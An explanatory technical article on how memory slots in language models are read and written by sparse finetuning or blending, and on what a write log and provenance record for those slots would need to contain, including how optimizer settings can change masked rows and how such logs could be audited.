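# Write logs and provenance records for memory slots in language models

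## How memory slots are read and written

A write log for memory slots is a running record of how learning changes one part of a language model, a large lookup table whose separately addressable rows are the slots. For each update, it lists which texts caused the change, which rows changed, when, and by how much. The provenance record is the part of the log that links those texts to their sources, such as a document, a user's message or a dataset entry. These logs suit only models that keep some of their knowledge in such a table and can learn a new fact by changing a few hundred or a few thousand rows. Nobody appears to have published a model of this kind that keeps a lasting log, but the reads and writes that a log would have to record are well documented, including their equations.

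### From the feed-forward block to a table

A language model takes in text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predicts the token that comes next. Nearly all current ones are transformers, stacks of similar layers that pass along one vector, a list of numbers, for each token. Inside a layer an attention block mixes information across tokens, and a feed-forward block then works on each token's vector by itself. Goyal, Kanchi and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning*, give the feed-forward block in its plain form:

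$$\text{FFN}(x) = W_2\,\sigma(W_1 x)$$

Here $x$ is the token's vector. The matrix $W_1$ expands it, the function $\sigma$ damps or passes individual entries, and $W_2$ returns the result to the original length. These parameters are called dense weights because every one of them is used to process every token. A training step on a single sentence slightly changes nearly all of them, which also affects how the model handles unrelated text. Machine-learning researchers call the resulting loss of old abilities catastrophic forgetting. A log of changed parameters would not help locate a change within such a block, because each record would list nearly the whole block.

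A memory layer puts a table where the feed-forward block was. Each slot in the table holds a key, which determines when the model reads the row, and a value, which is what the row contributes. Berges, Oğuz and colleagues (2024), in *Memory Layers at Scale*, describe the lookup for one token in three lines:

$$\mathcal{I} = \text{TopK}(K q, k), \qquad s = \text{softmax}(K_{\mathcal{I}}\, q), \qquad y = \sum_{i \in \mathcal{I}} s_i v_i$$

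The layer first computes a query $q$ from the token's vector. It scores each slot by the inner product of $q$ with the slot's key, which is high when the two vectors point the same way, and keeps the $k$ slots with the highest scores. Softmax turns those $k$ scores into positive weights that add up to one, and the output $y$ is the weighted sum of the $k$ values. For example, if $k$ is 2 and the two best keys score 2 and 1, $y$ is 0.73 times the first value plus 0.27 times the second. The remaining slots, perhaps a million of them, contribute nothing. Berges and colleagues then pass $y$ through a gate, a pair of ordinary matrices that scale its entries up or down depending on the token's vector.

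Most designs run several lookups, called heads, in parallel and sum the results. Each head has its own queries and keys, but all heads share the same values. A model reads a slot when any head selects it, and the read set of a text is all the slots read for its tokens.

Scoring every key takes a lot of computation once the table has millions of rows. *Large Memory Layers with Product Keys* (Lample, Sablayrolles and colleagues, 2019) reduces this by building each key from two halves that slots share. With 128 first halves and 128 second halves, each pairing makes one key, so 256 stored half-keys address 128 × 128 = 16,384 slots. The layer also splits the query in two and scores each part against its own 128 half-keys. A slot's score is the sum of its two half-scores. This method still finds the exact $k$ best slots, because each half of such a slot must be among the $k$ best on its side. Otherwise,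 $k$ other slots with the same partner half would score higher. The layer therefore only has to compare $k \times k$ candidates. For a table of 1,024 × 1,024 slots, Lample and colleagues estimate that this cuts the computation by a factor of about a thousand.

With product keys, each slot has its own value but shares its half-keys with other slots. In the 16,384-slot table, each half-key serves 128 slots, so updating one half-key would change the conditions under which the model reads all 128. A log of slot changes therefore stays simple only if the keys are fixed.

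Lample and colleagues found that a 12-layer transformer with one memory layer predicted text better than a 24-layer transformer without one. Berges and colleagues scaled the design to 64 million slots attached to a 1.3-billion-parameter model. On factual questions, this model came close to a 7-billion-parameter model trained with ten times the computation. They also let three layers read from one shared pool of slots, so a slot number alone does not identify which layer used the slot.

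### Writing by gradient

A batch is the group of texts that one update step uses. The training procedure runs the batch through the model, measures how wrong the predictions were (the loss, $L$), and computes the gradient: for each stored number, how the loss would respond to a small change in it. For the value $v_i$ of slot $i$, and one head, the gradient is

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial v_i} = \sum_t s_{t,i}\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial y_t}$$

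where $t$ runs over the tokens of the batch and $s_{t,i}$ is the weight that slot $i$ had at token $t$. The weight is zero wherever the lookup passed the slot over, so a slot that no token read has a gradient of exactly zero. The update then subtracts a small multiple of the gradient. That change to the stored numbers is a write, and the write set of a batch is every slot whose stored numbers the update changed.

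Without further limits, this rule writes to almost every slot the batch reads. A batch of 64 short texts of 64 tokens each, at 128 reads per token, makes up to 524,288 lookups, and many of them land on slots that help with grammar or common words. In *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025) found that updating all the slots a batch reads still causes forgetting. To reduce this, their method, sparse memory finetuning, writes only to slots that the batch reads unusually often.

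To find those slots they borrowed TF-IDF, a score that search engines use to pick out the words that distinguish one document from the rest. Before finetuning begins, they run 1,000 random batches of generic pretraining text through the model and store, for each slot, the number of batches that read it. These background figures never change afterwards. For each new batch they count how often it reads each slot and compute

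$$\text{score}(i) = \frac{r_i}{R}\,\log\frac{N + 1}{n_i + 1}$$

The first factor is the slot's share of all reads in the batch, where $r_i$ is the number of reads of slot $i$ and $R$ is the total over all slots. In the second factor, $N$ is the number of background batches, here 1,000, and $n_i$ is the number of those batches in which slot $i$ was read at least once. In a batch with 500,000 reads, a slot with 2,000 reads scores zero if it was also read in all 1,000 background batches, because the logarithm of 1,001/1,001 is zero. A slot with only 200 reads that was read in nine background batches ranks higher, with a score of 0.0004 × log(100.1), or about 0.0018.

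The procedure selects the $t$ highest-scoring slots and uses a mask to let gradients reach only their values. The mask does not change the forward pass, so every slot in the read set still contributes to the output. Keys, gate matrices and the rest of the model stay fixed. Lin and colleagues also replaced the usual optimizer, AdamW, with plain gradient descent, partly because AdamW's momentum and weight decay interact badly with sparse updates. Momentum and weight decay can change slots that the mask left out, which matters a good deal for a write log.

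Their model had a single memory layer, and the keys and everything below that layer were fixed. A given text therefore always produces the same query and reads the same slots, however many updates have been made, and only the contents of those slots change. They do not mention this property. It does not hold in a model with memory at several depths, because a write at a lower layer alters the vectors that reach the higher ones.

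### What the experiments measured

Lin and colleagues replaced the feed-forward block in layer 12 of a 22-layer, 1.3-billion-parameter model with a memory layer of one million slots. Each slot's value is 1,024 numbers long. Four heads each read 32 slots per token, for a total of 128 reads (the paper gives 1,024 at one point, apparently by mistake). The original block had about 50 million parameters, all used for every token.

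In one task, the model had to learn 1,000 facts from TriviaQA in sequence. Lin and colleagues turned each question into a statement, paraphrased it to fill a batch, and took an update step before moving on to the next fact, with $t$ = 500. The other task used the Wikipedia articles behind 100 SimpleQA questions, split into 1,824 chunks of about a paragraph each. Each batch held synthetic variations on one chunk, and $t$ was 10,000.

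The main result is that the model forgot much less with sparse memory finetuning than with the other methods, while learning the trivia equally well. On NaturalQuestions, a set of questions outside the new material, its F1 score (a measure of overlap between the given and the correct answer) fell by 89% after full finetuning, which updates every weight. The score fell by 71% with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices beside the fixed weights, and by 11% with sparse memory finetuning. On the document task, sparse memory finetuning also matched the target score of the other methods with much less forgetting.

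Optimizer choice probably does not explain the gap. When Lin and colleagues also used plain gradient descent for the two rival methods, the best full-finetuning run scored 0.65 on the new facts and its NaturalQuestions score fell to 0.01, while the sparse method scored more than 0.7 on the new facts. The choice of slots also mattered. Ranking slots by raw read counts, without the background correction, led to similar learning of the facts at $t$ = 500 but more forgetting, and the gap widened at $t$ = 50. The comparison between models is not fully even, because the memory model had retained more from pretraining and so started with a higher score than the dense model.

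Both tasks were easier to log than ordinary training, which mixes many sources in a batch. Each batch came from a single fact or a single paragraph, so identifying the batch that changed a slot would also have identified the source. In the document task, if each chunk received one step, the run made up to 1,824 × 10,000, or about 18 million, slot changes in a table of one million slots, an average of up to about 18 writes per slot. Even in a sparse scheme, then, many batches can contribute to a slot's current contents.

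### Smaller gains on a retrofitted model

Pretraining a model with memory layers takes a lot of compute, so Goyal and colleagues at the University of Michigan (April 2026) added the layers to an already trained model, Qwen-2.5-0.5B-Instruct. They replaced the feed-forward blocks of three layers with memory layers and trained the new layers on general instruction data until the model produced coherent text again. Sparse updates then taught the model trivia within a few hundred steps, faster than full finetuning and with less damage to its mathematical reasoning.

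In May, the same four published a more careful comparison, *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* (Gupta, Shah and colleagues, 2026). They gave each of three layers its own table of 16,384 slots, the 128 × 128 arrangement, and wrote to 512 slots per table at each step. That is 3.125% of the rows, or about 1.38 million numbers, compared with roughly 494 million for full finetuning. The target task was MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical exams. They tested for forgetting with TriviaQA and with perplexity on Wikipedia text, a measure of how badly a model predicts words.

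| Method | MedMCQA accuracy | WikiText perplexity | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 34.4% | 13.15 | 25.6% |
| Memory added beside the feed-forward block, KL rule | 36.9% | 12.72 | 25.2% |
| Memory in place of the feed-forward block, KL rule | 35.4% | 16.58 | 17.9% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.47 | 19.3% |
| Full finetuning | 39.8% | 18.91 | 16.3% |

In this study, sparse writes still caused less forgetting than LoRA and full finetuning, but they also produced less learning. They gained 2.5 points, or 25 questions on a 1,000-question test slice, while LoRA gained 4.6 points and full finetuning 5.4. They did well only when the original block stayed in place beside the table. Gupta and colleagues call the study work in progress, and it covers one small model and one subject. Lin's model had its memory layer from the start of pretraining, which may account for much of the difference,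 though nobody has tested that factor separately.

Both Michigan papers also try another way of choosing slots. The KL rule (after the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another) scores a slot by

$$\text{score}(i) = p_{\text{batch}}(i)\,\log\frac{p_{\text{batch}}(i) + \varepsilon}{p_{\text{bg}}(i) + \varepsilon}$$

where $p_{\text{batch}}(i)$ is the slot's share of reads in the batch, $p_{\text{bg}}(i)$ its share in the background text, and $\varepsilon$ a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. In the May version the background share counts individual reads. The two rules can disagree sharply. A slot that every background batch reads once or twice gets nothing from TF-IDF, yet it can score high under KL if the new batch reads it hundreds of times.

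The results do not show which rule is better. In the April paper, TF-IDF preserved more during TriviaQA training and KL did better on SimpleQA. In the May paper, KL kept perplexity lower and TF-IDF kept more trivia. With memory beside the original block, the model learned almost nothing with TF-IDF (34.6%, against 34.4% at the start). The choice matters for a log because the same batch leaves a different write set under each rule, and the slots each rule selects also depend on the background text.

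The April code already does a small part of what a logger would do. A hook on each value table counts how many times the batch reads each slot, and the training loop uses the counts to build its mask. Goyal and colleagues describe no other use for the counts.

### Writing by blending during a conversation

Gradient writes need a loss and a backward pass. A different kind of write changes slots while the model is in use, with neither. Jeong (2026), in *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Decoder-Only LLMs*, attaches a bank of 64 slots to GPT-2, a 124-million-parameter model from 2019 whose own weights stay fixed. At each turn of a conversation a small trained component scores every slot against the model's internal vectors for that turn, picks the eight best matches, and blends new content into them:

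$$\text{new slot} = g \times \text{old slot} + (1 - g) \times \text{new content}$$

with $g$ = 0.95. The new content is a weighted average of the vectors for the current turn, and the other 56 slots stay as they were. Each write therefore replaces 5% of a slot. Whatever one turn contributes fades with every later write to the same slot, and after 14 more of them less than half of that contribution remains.

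The model reads all 64 slots at every turn, instead of selecting the top $k$ as a memory layer does, so a record of which slots it read would carry no information. It changes only eight slots per turn, but the average slot is still written once every eight turns, and after a long conversation each one holds a mixture of content from different turns. Jeong recommends that deployed systems let users inspect, edit and delete stored entries, but it is hard to see how this would work when no entry corresponds to a single remark.

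Jeong measured modest recall. On LoCoMo, a benchmark of very long conversations, disabling the memory lowered F1 by 17.2 points on questions about recent turns and by 7.1 points at the longest lags. Those figures come from one benchmark and one training run. *Trained Persistent Memory for Frozen Encoder–Decoder LLMs* (Jeong, 2026), a companion study, uses nearly the same blending rule on Flan-T5-XL, a model with about three billion parameters. Jeong presents it as a low-budget pilot.

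### Lookup tables in released models

Large lookup memories are now in commercial use, but they are read-only after release. In September 2026 the Chinese AI company DeepSeek (2026) put DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, a model with 552 billion parameters, on its paid service. The weights are free to download under the permissive MIT license, as Franzen reported in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash debuts* (2026). Two of the model's 40 layers contain a lookup module that DeepSeek calls Engram. *Conditional Memory via Scalable Lookup* (2026), the paper that introduced Engram, motivates it with the name "Diana, Princess of Wales". An ordinary model uses several layers to combine those tokens into a representation of one person, which a single table lookup could in principle do.

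Engram finds rows by hashing recent tokens and has no learned keys. Huang and Liu (2026) explain in *Placing LLM Lookup Tables by Per-Layer Prefetch Deadlines* that, for every token, the module takes the last two, three and four tokens and hashes each of these sequences eight times, which yields 24 row numbers in a table of 384 million rows. A hash is a fixed formula that turns its input into a seemingly arbitrary number, so different phrases can land on the same row. A gate then decides how strongly the retrieved rows count in context. The two tables take up 203 gigabytes and hold much of what the model can recall. In *Let the Gate Decide*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) set them to zero, and accuracy on PopQA, a test about obscure people and works, fell by 36.8 points from about 52%. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next uses a similar table, and Huang and Liu list LongCat and Gemma 4 among the models with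 related designs.

Hashing would make the read half of a log easy to produce. The rows that a text reads depend only on its tokens, and Huang and Liu reproduced the row numbers exactly on an ordinary processor without running the model. With learned keys, finding a read set takes a forward pass through every layer below the table. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), DeepSeek's technical report, lists an update method that the Engram tables share with the token embeddings and the prediction head, but those updates happen during training, and the rows are read-only in service. A complete write log for these tables would therefore have to begin inside DeepSeek's own training run. Anyone who downloads the weights could start a later log by finetuning selected rows, but neither Huang and Liu nor Chen and colleagues attempt this. Both study how to store and serve the tables efficiently.

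## What a write log has to contain

At its simplest, a write log has one line for each slot that an update changed. Take a table of six slots, each holding a single number and all starting at 0. Three batches arrive in order, and each reads only the slots it writes. Batch A adds 0.4 to slot 2 and 0.3 to slot 5. Batch B moves slot 5 halfway to 0.7, from 0.3 to 0.5, and adds 0.5 to slot 6. Batch C adds 0.1 to slot 1. The log has five lines:

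| Step | Batch | Slot | Old value | New value | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 2 | 0 | 0.4 | +0.4 |
| 1 | A | 5 | 0 | 0.3 | +0.3 |
| 2 | B | 5 | 0.3 | 0.5 | +0.2 |
| 2 | B | 6 | 0 | 0.5 | +0.5 |
| 3 | C | 1 | 0 | 0.1 | +0.1 |

After step 3, slots 1 to 6 hold 0.1, 0.4, 0, 0, 0.5 and 0.5. A reader can tell from the log that slot 6 got all its content from B, that slots 3 and 4 never changed, and that both A and B contributed to slot 5. The reader can also use the old values to restore the table's earlier contents, such as the 0.3 that slot 5 held after step 1.

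The third line is incomplete. Moving halfway to 0.7 is one step of gradient descent on the loss ½(v − 0.7)² with a learning rate of 0.5. The gradient at 0.3 is −0.4, so the slot gains 0.2. The same batch would have added a different amount if the slot had held a different number. To recompute the 0.2, a reader needs the old value, the batch, the loss and the learning rate, so a usable entry needs more fields than this one has.

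### The fields of an entry

No standard for such entries exists. The fields below follow from what the published training procedures take as input.

| Field | What it holds | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| Step | The running number of the update | Puts writes in order even if a clock jumps |
| Time | Date and clock time | Ties an update to outside events, such as the withdrawal of a document |
| Batch identifier | A pointer to the exact texts of the batch | Connects a change to its sources |
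| Slot numbers | The table and the row of each changed slot | Locates the change |
| Old values or changes | Each row before the update, or the difference | Allows someone to reverse the change |
| Learning rate and optimizer settings | The step size, momentum and weight decay | Explains the size of the change |
| Seed | The starting value of the random number generators | Allows a rerun to make the same random choices |
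| Code version | The training program, its libraries and its options | Fixes the rules that chose and changed the slots |
| Background-statistics version | The read counts used to rank slots | Explains the choice of slots |

The batch identifier has to lead to the exact texts, because the name of a fact is not specific enough. When Lin and colleagues taught their model a trivia fact, each batch consisted of paraphrases, and different paraphrases read different slots. Keeping the texts is safer than keeping a seed, which could regenerate the paraphrases only if the model that wrote them still existed and ran identically. The provenance record then links the texts to the documents or messages they came from. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of record-keeping in AI agents, also treats accountability for memory as starting when the memory is written.

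A write log has to record the code version, because rules with the same name can use different formulas. The Michigan group's two papers both score slots with a rule called KL, but in April, Goyal and colleagues computed the background share from the number of background batches that read a slot, while in May, Gupta and colleagues used the number of individual reads. An entry that gave only "KL" would not be enough to tell which slots the rule would pick. The log also has to record the program's options, because a true-or-false option in the April program switches between KL and TF-IDF.

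The background counts also affect which slots change. When Lin and colleagues computed them from the TriviaQA training questions instead of generic pretraining text, the model learned slightly less and forgot significantly more, because the ranking no longer protected slots used for other kinds of text. The counts stay fixed during a run, so a log needs to store them only once, and each entry can refer to them by version. At 4 bytes per slot, the counts for a million slots take up about 4 MB.

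### Slots read, selected and changed

A write log has to distinguish three sets of slots involved in an update, or it will mislead its readers. The first is the read set. The second is the part of the read set that the selection rule picks to receive gradients. The third is the write set, which contains only the slots whose stored contents are changed by the optimizer, the procedure that turns gradients into new numbers.

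Goyal and colleagues' program already holds the read counts and the selected slots in memory while it builds its mask, so saving them would take little extra work. It does not record which slots changed. The selected slots are not a reliable substitute, because an update can change slots outside the selection or leave selected slots unchanged.

A slot selected for an update can stay the same because of rounding. *NeMo-DCR* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this on dense weights during reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward). The weights were stored in BF16, a 2-byte number format with about two to three significant decimal digits, and most updates were too small to reach the next number the format could represent. Across six open models, only 0.6% to 1.2% of the stored numbers changed per step, averaged over the first five steps. Lin and colleagues used far larger learning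 rates, so rounding probably affected few of their selected rows, but a log should still allow for it.

The opposite error, a change outside the selection, matters more.

### Why a masked slot can still move

The gradient mask sets the gradients of unselected slots to zero before the optimizer runs, but with some optimizers the slots still move. AdamW, the standard choice for language models, belongs to a family of optimizers that *Cautious Weight Decay* (2025) summarizes in one update rule:

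$$x_{t+1} = (1 - \eta_t\lambda)\,x_t - \eta_t u_t$$

Here $x_t$ is a stored number at step $t$, $\eta_t$ is the learning rate and $\lambda$ is the weight decay. The term $u_t$ is a running average of past gradients (the momentum) divided by the square root of a running average of their squares. Even when the current gradient is zero, the factor $1 - \eta_t\lambda$ shrinks the number towards zero. The momentum also stays non-zero for many steps after an earlier gradient, so $u_t$ keeps changing the number.

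PyTorch is the software library researchers use to train most language models. In a post on its forum, *Applying optimizer to a slice of a variable*, a user starts with four numbers, all equal to 1, and runs AdamW with a learning rate of 1 on a loss that involves only the first two. After one step, the other two are 0.99. Weight decay explains the whole change, since PyTorch sets it to 0.01 by default and 1 − 1 × 0.01 = 0.99. The user blames momentum, but those two numbers had no earlier gradients to average.

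The user then splits the numbers into two groups and lowers the learning rate to 0.1. In step one, the first group moves from 1 to 0.8990. In step two, its gradient is zero, but it still moves to 0.8311. By the update rule, weight decay accounts for 0.0009 of that second move and leftover momentum for 0.0670, which is about two thirds of what the gradient contributed in step one.

The leftover share is larger later in training. By default, AdamW's average of past gradients keeps 90% of its value at each step. If a row gets a gradient at only one step, well into a run with a steady learning rate, momentum moves the row about a tenth of the eventual total in that step and the other nine tenths during later batches. A log that listed only selected rows would therefore record a small part of the batch's effect, and a log that compared the table before and after each step would assign the rest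 to the wrong batches.

In the six-slot example, weight decay alone would make the log of selected slots inaccurate. If the optimizer shrank every slot by 1% at each step, slot 2 would hold 0.4 after A, 0.396 after B and about 0.392 after C, but the log would still show 0.4.

Gupta and colleagues describe the combination that causes this: they mask the gradients of unselected rows, call those rows frozen for the step, and train with AdamW. They mention neither their weight-decay setting nor any step that restores the rows. If they kept the default of 0.01, each step at their peak learning rate of 0.0005 would have multiplied every number in the unselected rows by 0.999995. Over their 11,250 steps (three passes through 60,000 examples, 16 at a time), with the learning rate falling along a cosine curve, those numbers would have shrunk by about 3%. This may not have affected their results much,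 but a log of selected rows would have missed changes to the other rows at nearly every step. Goyal and colleagues also conclude that unused slots stay unchanged because the mask zeroes their gradients, but that depends on the optimizer, which they do not name.

Changing to stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which just subtracts a multiple of the gradient, solves the problem only if momentum and weight decay are both off. In another forum thread, *How to freeze or fix the specific(subset, partial) weight in convolution filter*, a user trained with SGD, a momentum of 0.9 and a small weight decay, and found that weights with zeroed gradients still changed. The weights still changed after the user set momentum to zero, and stopped changing only when the user also set weight decay to zero.

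Software libraries also differ in how they treat unused rows. According to its documentation, Keras's Adam optimizer applies momentum to parts of a table even if the forward pass did not use them. PyTorch offers a variant, SparseAdam, that updates only the entries with non-zero gradients. A reader therefore can't tell from the word "Adam" in a log entry which rows could have changed.

A logger can get a true write set by comparing rows before and after each step. With plain SGD, it has to compare only the selected rows, because no others can change. With any other optimizer, it can compare the whole table. For a million slots of 1,024 numbers each, this takes a second copy of about 4.1 GB and a full scan at every step. Jiang and colleagues do this for entire models. Their system keeps a copy of the last committed weights in ordinary computer memory and compares the stored bits, which also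 detects a zero that changed its sign. For a model with 550 billion parameters, the copy takes about 36 GB on each of 32 training processes.

The forum's advice is to restore the protected values after every step. This keeps the table correct, but AdamW's running averages still include old gradients. If a row is selected at steps 3 and 5, its change at step 5 includes part of batch 3's gradient, and a row-by-row comparison cannot separate the two batches' contributions. With plain SGD, the log takes fewer resources to write and is easier to interpret. Plain SGD also reduced forgetting in Lin and colleagues' experiments, so it has few drawbacks.

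### When the read set can be recomputed

Knowing which slots a text reads is useful long after an update, for example to find which batches could have influenced the answer to a particular question. In Lin and colleagues' model, updates change only the values in the single memory layer, so a text always reads the same slots with the same weights. Anyone with the text can recompute these by running the first 11 layers, the attention block of layer 12 and the lookup, without an old checkpoint. In principle, the log need not store the selected slots either, because they can be computed from the read counts, the background counts and $t$, the number of slots to select.

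Recomputing the reads may not reproduce the original set exactly. Padding affects the counts, so Lin and colleagues left out reads at padding positions. Each head keeps the 32 best keys, and different hardware can round scores differently, so a slot ranked 32nd on one machine could rank 33rd on another. A few such swaps would not be surprising among the half a million lookups in a trivia batch. Storing a checksum of the original read set would at least reveal a mismatch.

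Recomputation is harder when a model has memory at several depths. Gupta and colleagues placed separate tables at layers 6, 12 and 18 and trained all three. A text always reads the same slots at layer 6, but at layers 12 and 18, writes to lower tables change the queries, so the same text can read different slots before and after an update. Recomputing its original reads at those layers would require rebuilding the model as it was at the step when they occurred. If several layers share a single table, as in the largest design of Berges and colleagues, a write to that table can also change which slots a text reads.

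Saving the read set at the time is much simpler. One bit per slot takes 2 KB per step for a table of 16,384 slots, or 23 MB per table over Gupta and colleagues' whole run. A million slots need 125 KB per step. A full list of which token read which slot is much larger. For one trivia batch it takes about 2 MB, as much space as the changed values.

Tables that find rows by hashing tokens, as DeepSeek's Engram does, have stable addresses at any depth. *Think Twice* (2026), the technical report on the Metis-1.6 models, describes a memory of this kind in which the preceding two and three tokens each determine eight rows, whatever the rest of the network has learned. The report also shows that rows with stable addresses can have little influence. In both models, the gates that let retrieved rows into the computation nearly closed during training, so the memory changed the main vector by less than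 0.85% of its length. Even a perfect write log for those tables would have tracked rows that hardly affected any answer. The developer released the models without the memory.

### How much space the log takes

Nobody has measured the size of such a log, but Lin and colleagues' settings are enough to estimate it. The estimates below assume 4-byte numbers, one update step per batch and plain SGD. They count only slot numbers and old values, since the remaining fields take up very little space.

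| Run | Slot numbers per step | Old values per step | Steps | Whole run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trivia facts, 500 slots per step | 2 KB | 2 MB | 1,000 | 2 MB of numbers, 2 GB of values |
| Document chunks, 10,000 slots per step | 40 KB | 41 MB | 1,824 | 73 MB of numbers, 75 GB of values |
| All weights of a dense 1.3-billion-parameter model | none | 5.2 GB | 1,000 | 5.2 TB of values |

A log that lists only which slots each batch changed, without any values, would fit in 73 MB for the document run, and an index from slots back to batches would take about as much again. Values take up nearly all of the space in a full log. At 10,000 slots per step, 100 steps of old values are as large as the whole 4.1 GB table. A team that needs to return to only a few points in time can save copies of the table instead. Storing every old value is worthwhile when someone may need to go back to any step or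 examine a single batch. For rerunning updates, a record of as little as 32 bytes per step can be enough, because the rerun recomputes the values.

Part of the memory-slot log's size advantage in the table comes from comparing it with the most wasteful kind of dense-weight log. The 5.2 GB per step assumes that every number changes and that the log stores each one uncompressed. In Jiang and colleagues' tests on a 120-billion-parameter model, an update that changed 3% of the stored numbers compressed to about 2.4% of the model's size. The same ratio for a 1.3-billion-parameter model in BF16 would give about 62 MB per step, in the same range as the document run's 41 MB. Updates that teach a model new facts may not compress as well. The low real-world change rates came from reinforcement learning at a learning rate of one millionth, while Gupta and colleagues ran full finetuning at fifty times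 that rate. Many training programs also keep a 4-byte master copy of the weights, which changes at nearly every step even when the BF16 copy does not.

AdamW would also make the memory log larger. Gupta and colleagues' three tables hold about 44 million numbers, or 176 MB, and each step selects 1.38 million of them. Logging only the selected rows for 11,250 steps would take about 62 GB. If weight decay changed every row at every step, logging all the changes would take about 2 TB.

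### How many batches share a slot

The length of each slot's history matters more to a reader of the log than the log's total size. The document run averaged up to 18 writes per slot, while the trivia run averaged half a write per slot, with 500,000 writes in total.

How many slots are written by only one batch depends on how the writes are spread. If the trivia run's writes fell on slots at random, about 61% of slots would never change, 30% would change once and 9% would change more than once, so about three quarters of the changed slots would have been written by exactly one batch. Under the same assumption, practically no slot in the document run would have been written by only one batch.

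The selection rule favors slots that a text reads unusually often, so real writes are not spread randomly. Paragraphs from the same Wikipedia article probably favor many of the same slots, which would leave some untouched and give others histories much longer than 18 writes. Nobody has published the distribution of writes per slot, but adding a counter to Lin and colleagues' code would produce it.

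A write log is less useful for a smaller table that is written to more often. Gupta and colleagues selected 512 of 16,384 slots in each table at each of 11,250 steps, an average of about 350 writes per slot. Each batch contained 16 exam questions, so the log for an average slot would list about 350 batches and 5,600 questions, counting repeats. A reader would learn little from it about where any particular piece of medical knowledge came from.

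Updating fewer slots per step would shorten these histories. When Lin and colleagues looked at three trivia questions in detail, the model needed to train only 25 slots to answer two of them correctly and 100 to answer the third. Their main experiment used 500, which they found performed best overall, so keeping the log shorter and clearer might mean the model learns less.

### Exact values and rounded differences

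A log can store a slot's old value or the difference between the new and old values. In exact arithmetic, either is enough to recover the earlier state. Jiang and colleagues reject arithmetic differences because computers round, so adding (new − old) to the old value does not always give the new one.

The same thing happens in reverse when someone uses a log to undo a write. Suppose the format keeps three significant digits, the old value was 0.0123 and the new one is 10.0. The difference is 9.9877, which rounds to 9.99. Subtracting that from 10.0 gives 0.01, which loses about a fifth of the old value. The subtraction is exact when the two numbers have the same sign and are within a factor of two of each other. Errors arise with larger changes, which are more likely when the stored numbers are close to zero. Recording the optimizer's intended change, the learning rate times the gradient,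 is even less reliable, because the stored number is rounded after the change and may not move at all.

Jiang and colleagues built an open-source system for a related problem. In large reinforcement-learning setups, one group of computers trains the model while another, perhaps in a different region, generates text with it and needs the new weights after each step. Sending a full copy of a trillion-parameter model between two data-center regions took 87.5 minutes, so the system sends only the changes, in a form that reproduces the new weights bit for bit.

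An update can be recorded as an overwrite, which is the new value, or as an XOR mask, which marks the bits that differ between the old value and the new one. In an example from Jiang and colleagues, the bit pattern 3F01 (in hexadecimal, a compact notation for bits) becomes 3F02, and the mask is 0003. Flipping the marked bits of either pattern gives the other. Masks compress well because a small update leaves most of the leading bits unchanged. In a synthetic test, Jiang and colleagues found that compressed masks were 1.7 to 2.2 times smaller than compressed overwrites, with the greatest saving for the smallest updates.

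A mask could be used to undo or redo a write, but it gives the right answer only if the slot holds exactly the bits that the mask expects. To return slot 5 to its value before batch A, a reader would have to apply B's mask and then A's, and losing one mask would make all values before that write unrecoverable. A stored old value can be restored on its own, whatever the slot holds now. Old values are therefore the safer default, and masks are an option when space is short and none are missing.

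Jiang and colleagues' system can also recover from interrupted updates. If a machine fails halfway through an update, some weights are new and others old, and applying the masks again would flip the finished ones back. The system therefore repeats the whole update by overwriting the weights. A durable commit record names the new version as current only after every receiving machine has confirmed the update, and a replacement coordinator can read that record to find out whether to finish or retry. When Jiang and colleagues killed receiving machines every five steps in 50-step training runs, every update still ended with the correct bits.

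A write log has the same weak point. If the program crashes after changing the table but before saving the log entry, the log lacks a write that happened. If the program saves the entry first, a crash can leave the log listing a write that never happened. The program could instead save the old rows, change the table, and then mark the entry as complete. After a crash, the restarted program could find the unfinished entry and put the old rows back. NeMo-DCR is not a write log, because it is built for delivery and overwrites its comparison copy after each step, but it shows that exact change records and commit marks are workable at a scale far beyond any memory table.

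### What must not lie outside the log

Even an exact log of slot values can miss information that affects what the model does next. In *Transfiver*, Park, Yoon and Lim (2026) set a strict requirement for a related system, an assistant whose memory of past conversations a user can inspect and edit. Their requirement, "Nothing persistent outside S", means that the saved state S must include every lasting variable that came from the interactions and can affect future output. Temporary quantities within one step may stay out of S, but information from an interaction must not survive in an unlogged cache. They test this by saving the state, loading it into a fresh process and giving the original and restored processes the same next input. With the same random choices, both must produce the same output and next state.

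For a memory table that learns by gradient, the equivalent of S includes the table and AdamW's running averages, since the averages move slots at later steps. *Do We Need Adam?* (2026) counts 4 bytes per parameter for each of the two averages and 4 for the weight, so saving the averages would triple the log for each row. SGD without momentum has no such state. The equivalent of S also includes the position in the learning-rate schedule, the state of the random number generators, and any trainable numbers outside the table. One of Gupta and colleagues' variants has three such numbers, one per memory layer, which scale everything that the layer contributes. They take up 12 bytes per step, but each change to them affects every text that the model reads.

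An auditor could check a write log by adapting Park and colleagues' save-and-restore test. The auditor starts from the first checkpoint, applies every entry in order and compares the result with the live table bit by bit. This would expose unlogged writes. The auditor then gives the rebuilt and live models the same next batch, and a difference between the resulting writes would suggest that the log omits some state. In the six-slot example, a log kept under AdamW could pass the first check after step 3 but fail the second, because only the live optimizer would still carry momentum from batch C.

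Park and colleagues also tested what happens when a correction doesn't change the saved state, using 44 recorded conversations in which a user had given a value and later replaced it. When they only left the old value out of the text shown to the language model, it came back on the next turn in 31 conversations. When they retired it in the saved state, it never came back. All 44 states gave the same view after saving and reloading. But the saved version did not yet include importance, usage counts or provenance (where an entry came from), so the test covered only the part of the state that the model reads.

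## From a changed slot to a model's answer

In the six-slot example, batch A changed slot 5. Suppose the model later reads slot 5 while answering a question. The write log shows that A changed the slot, and when. A read record, a list of the slots the model looked up for the answer, shows that the model used slot 5. Concluding that the answer came from batch A also requires knowing that without A's change the answer would have been different, or at least less likely, and neither record contains that information.

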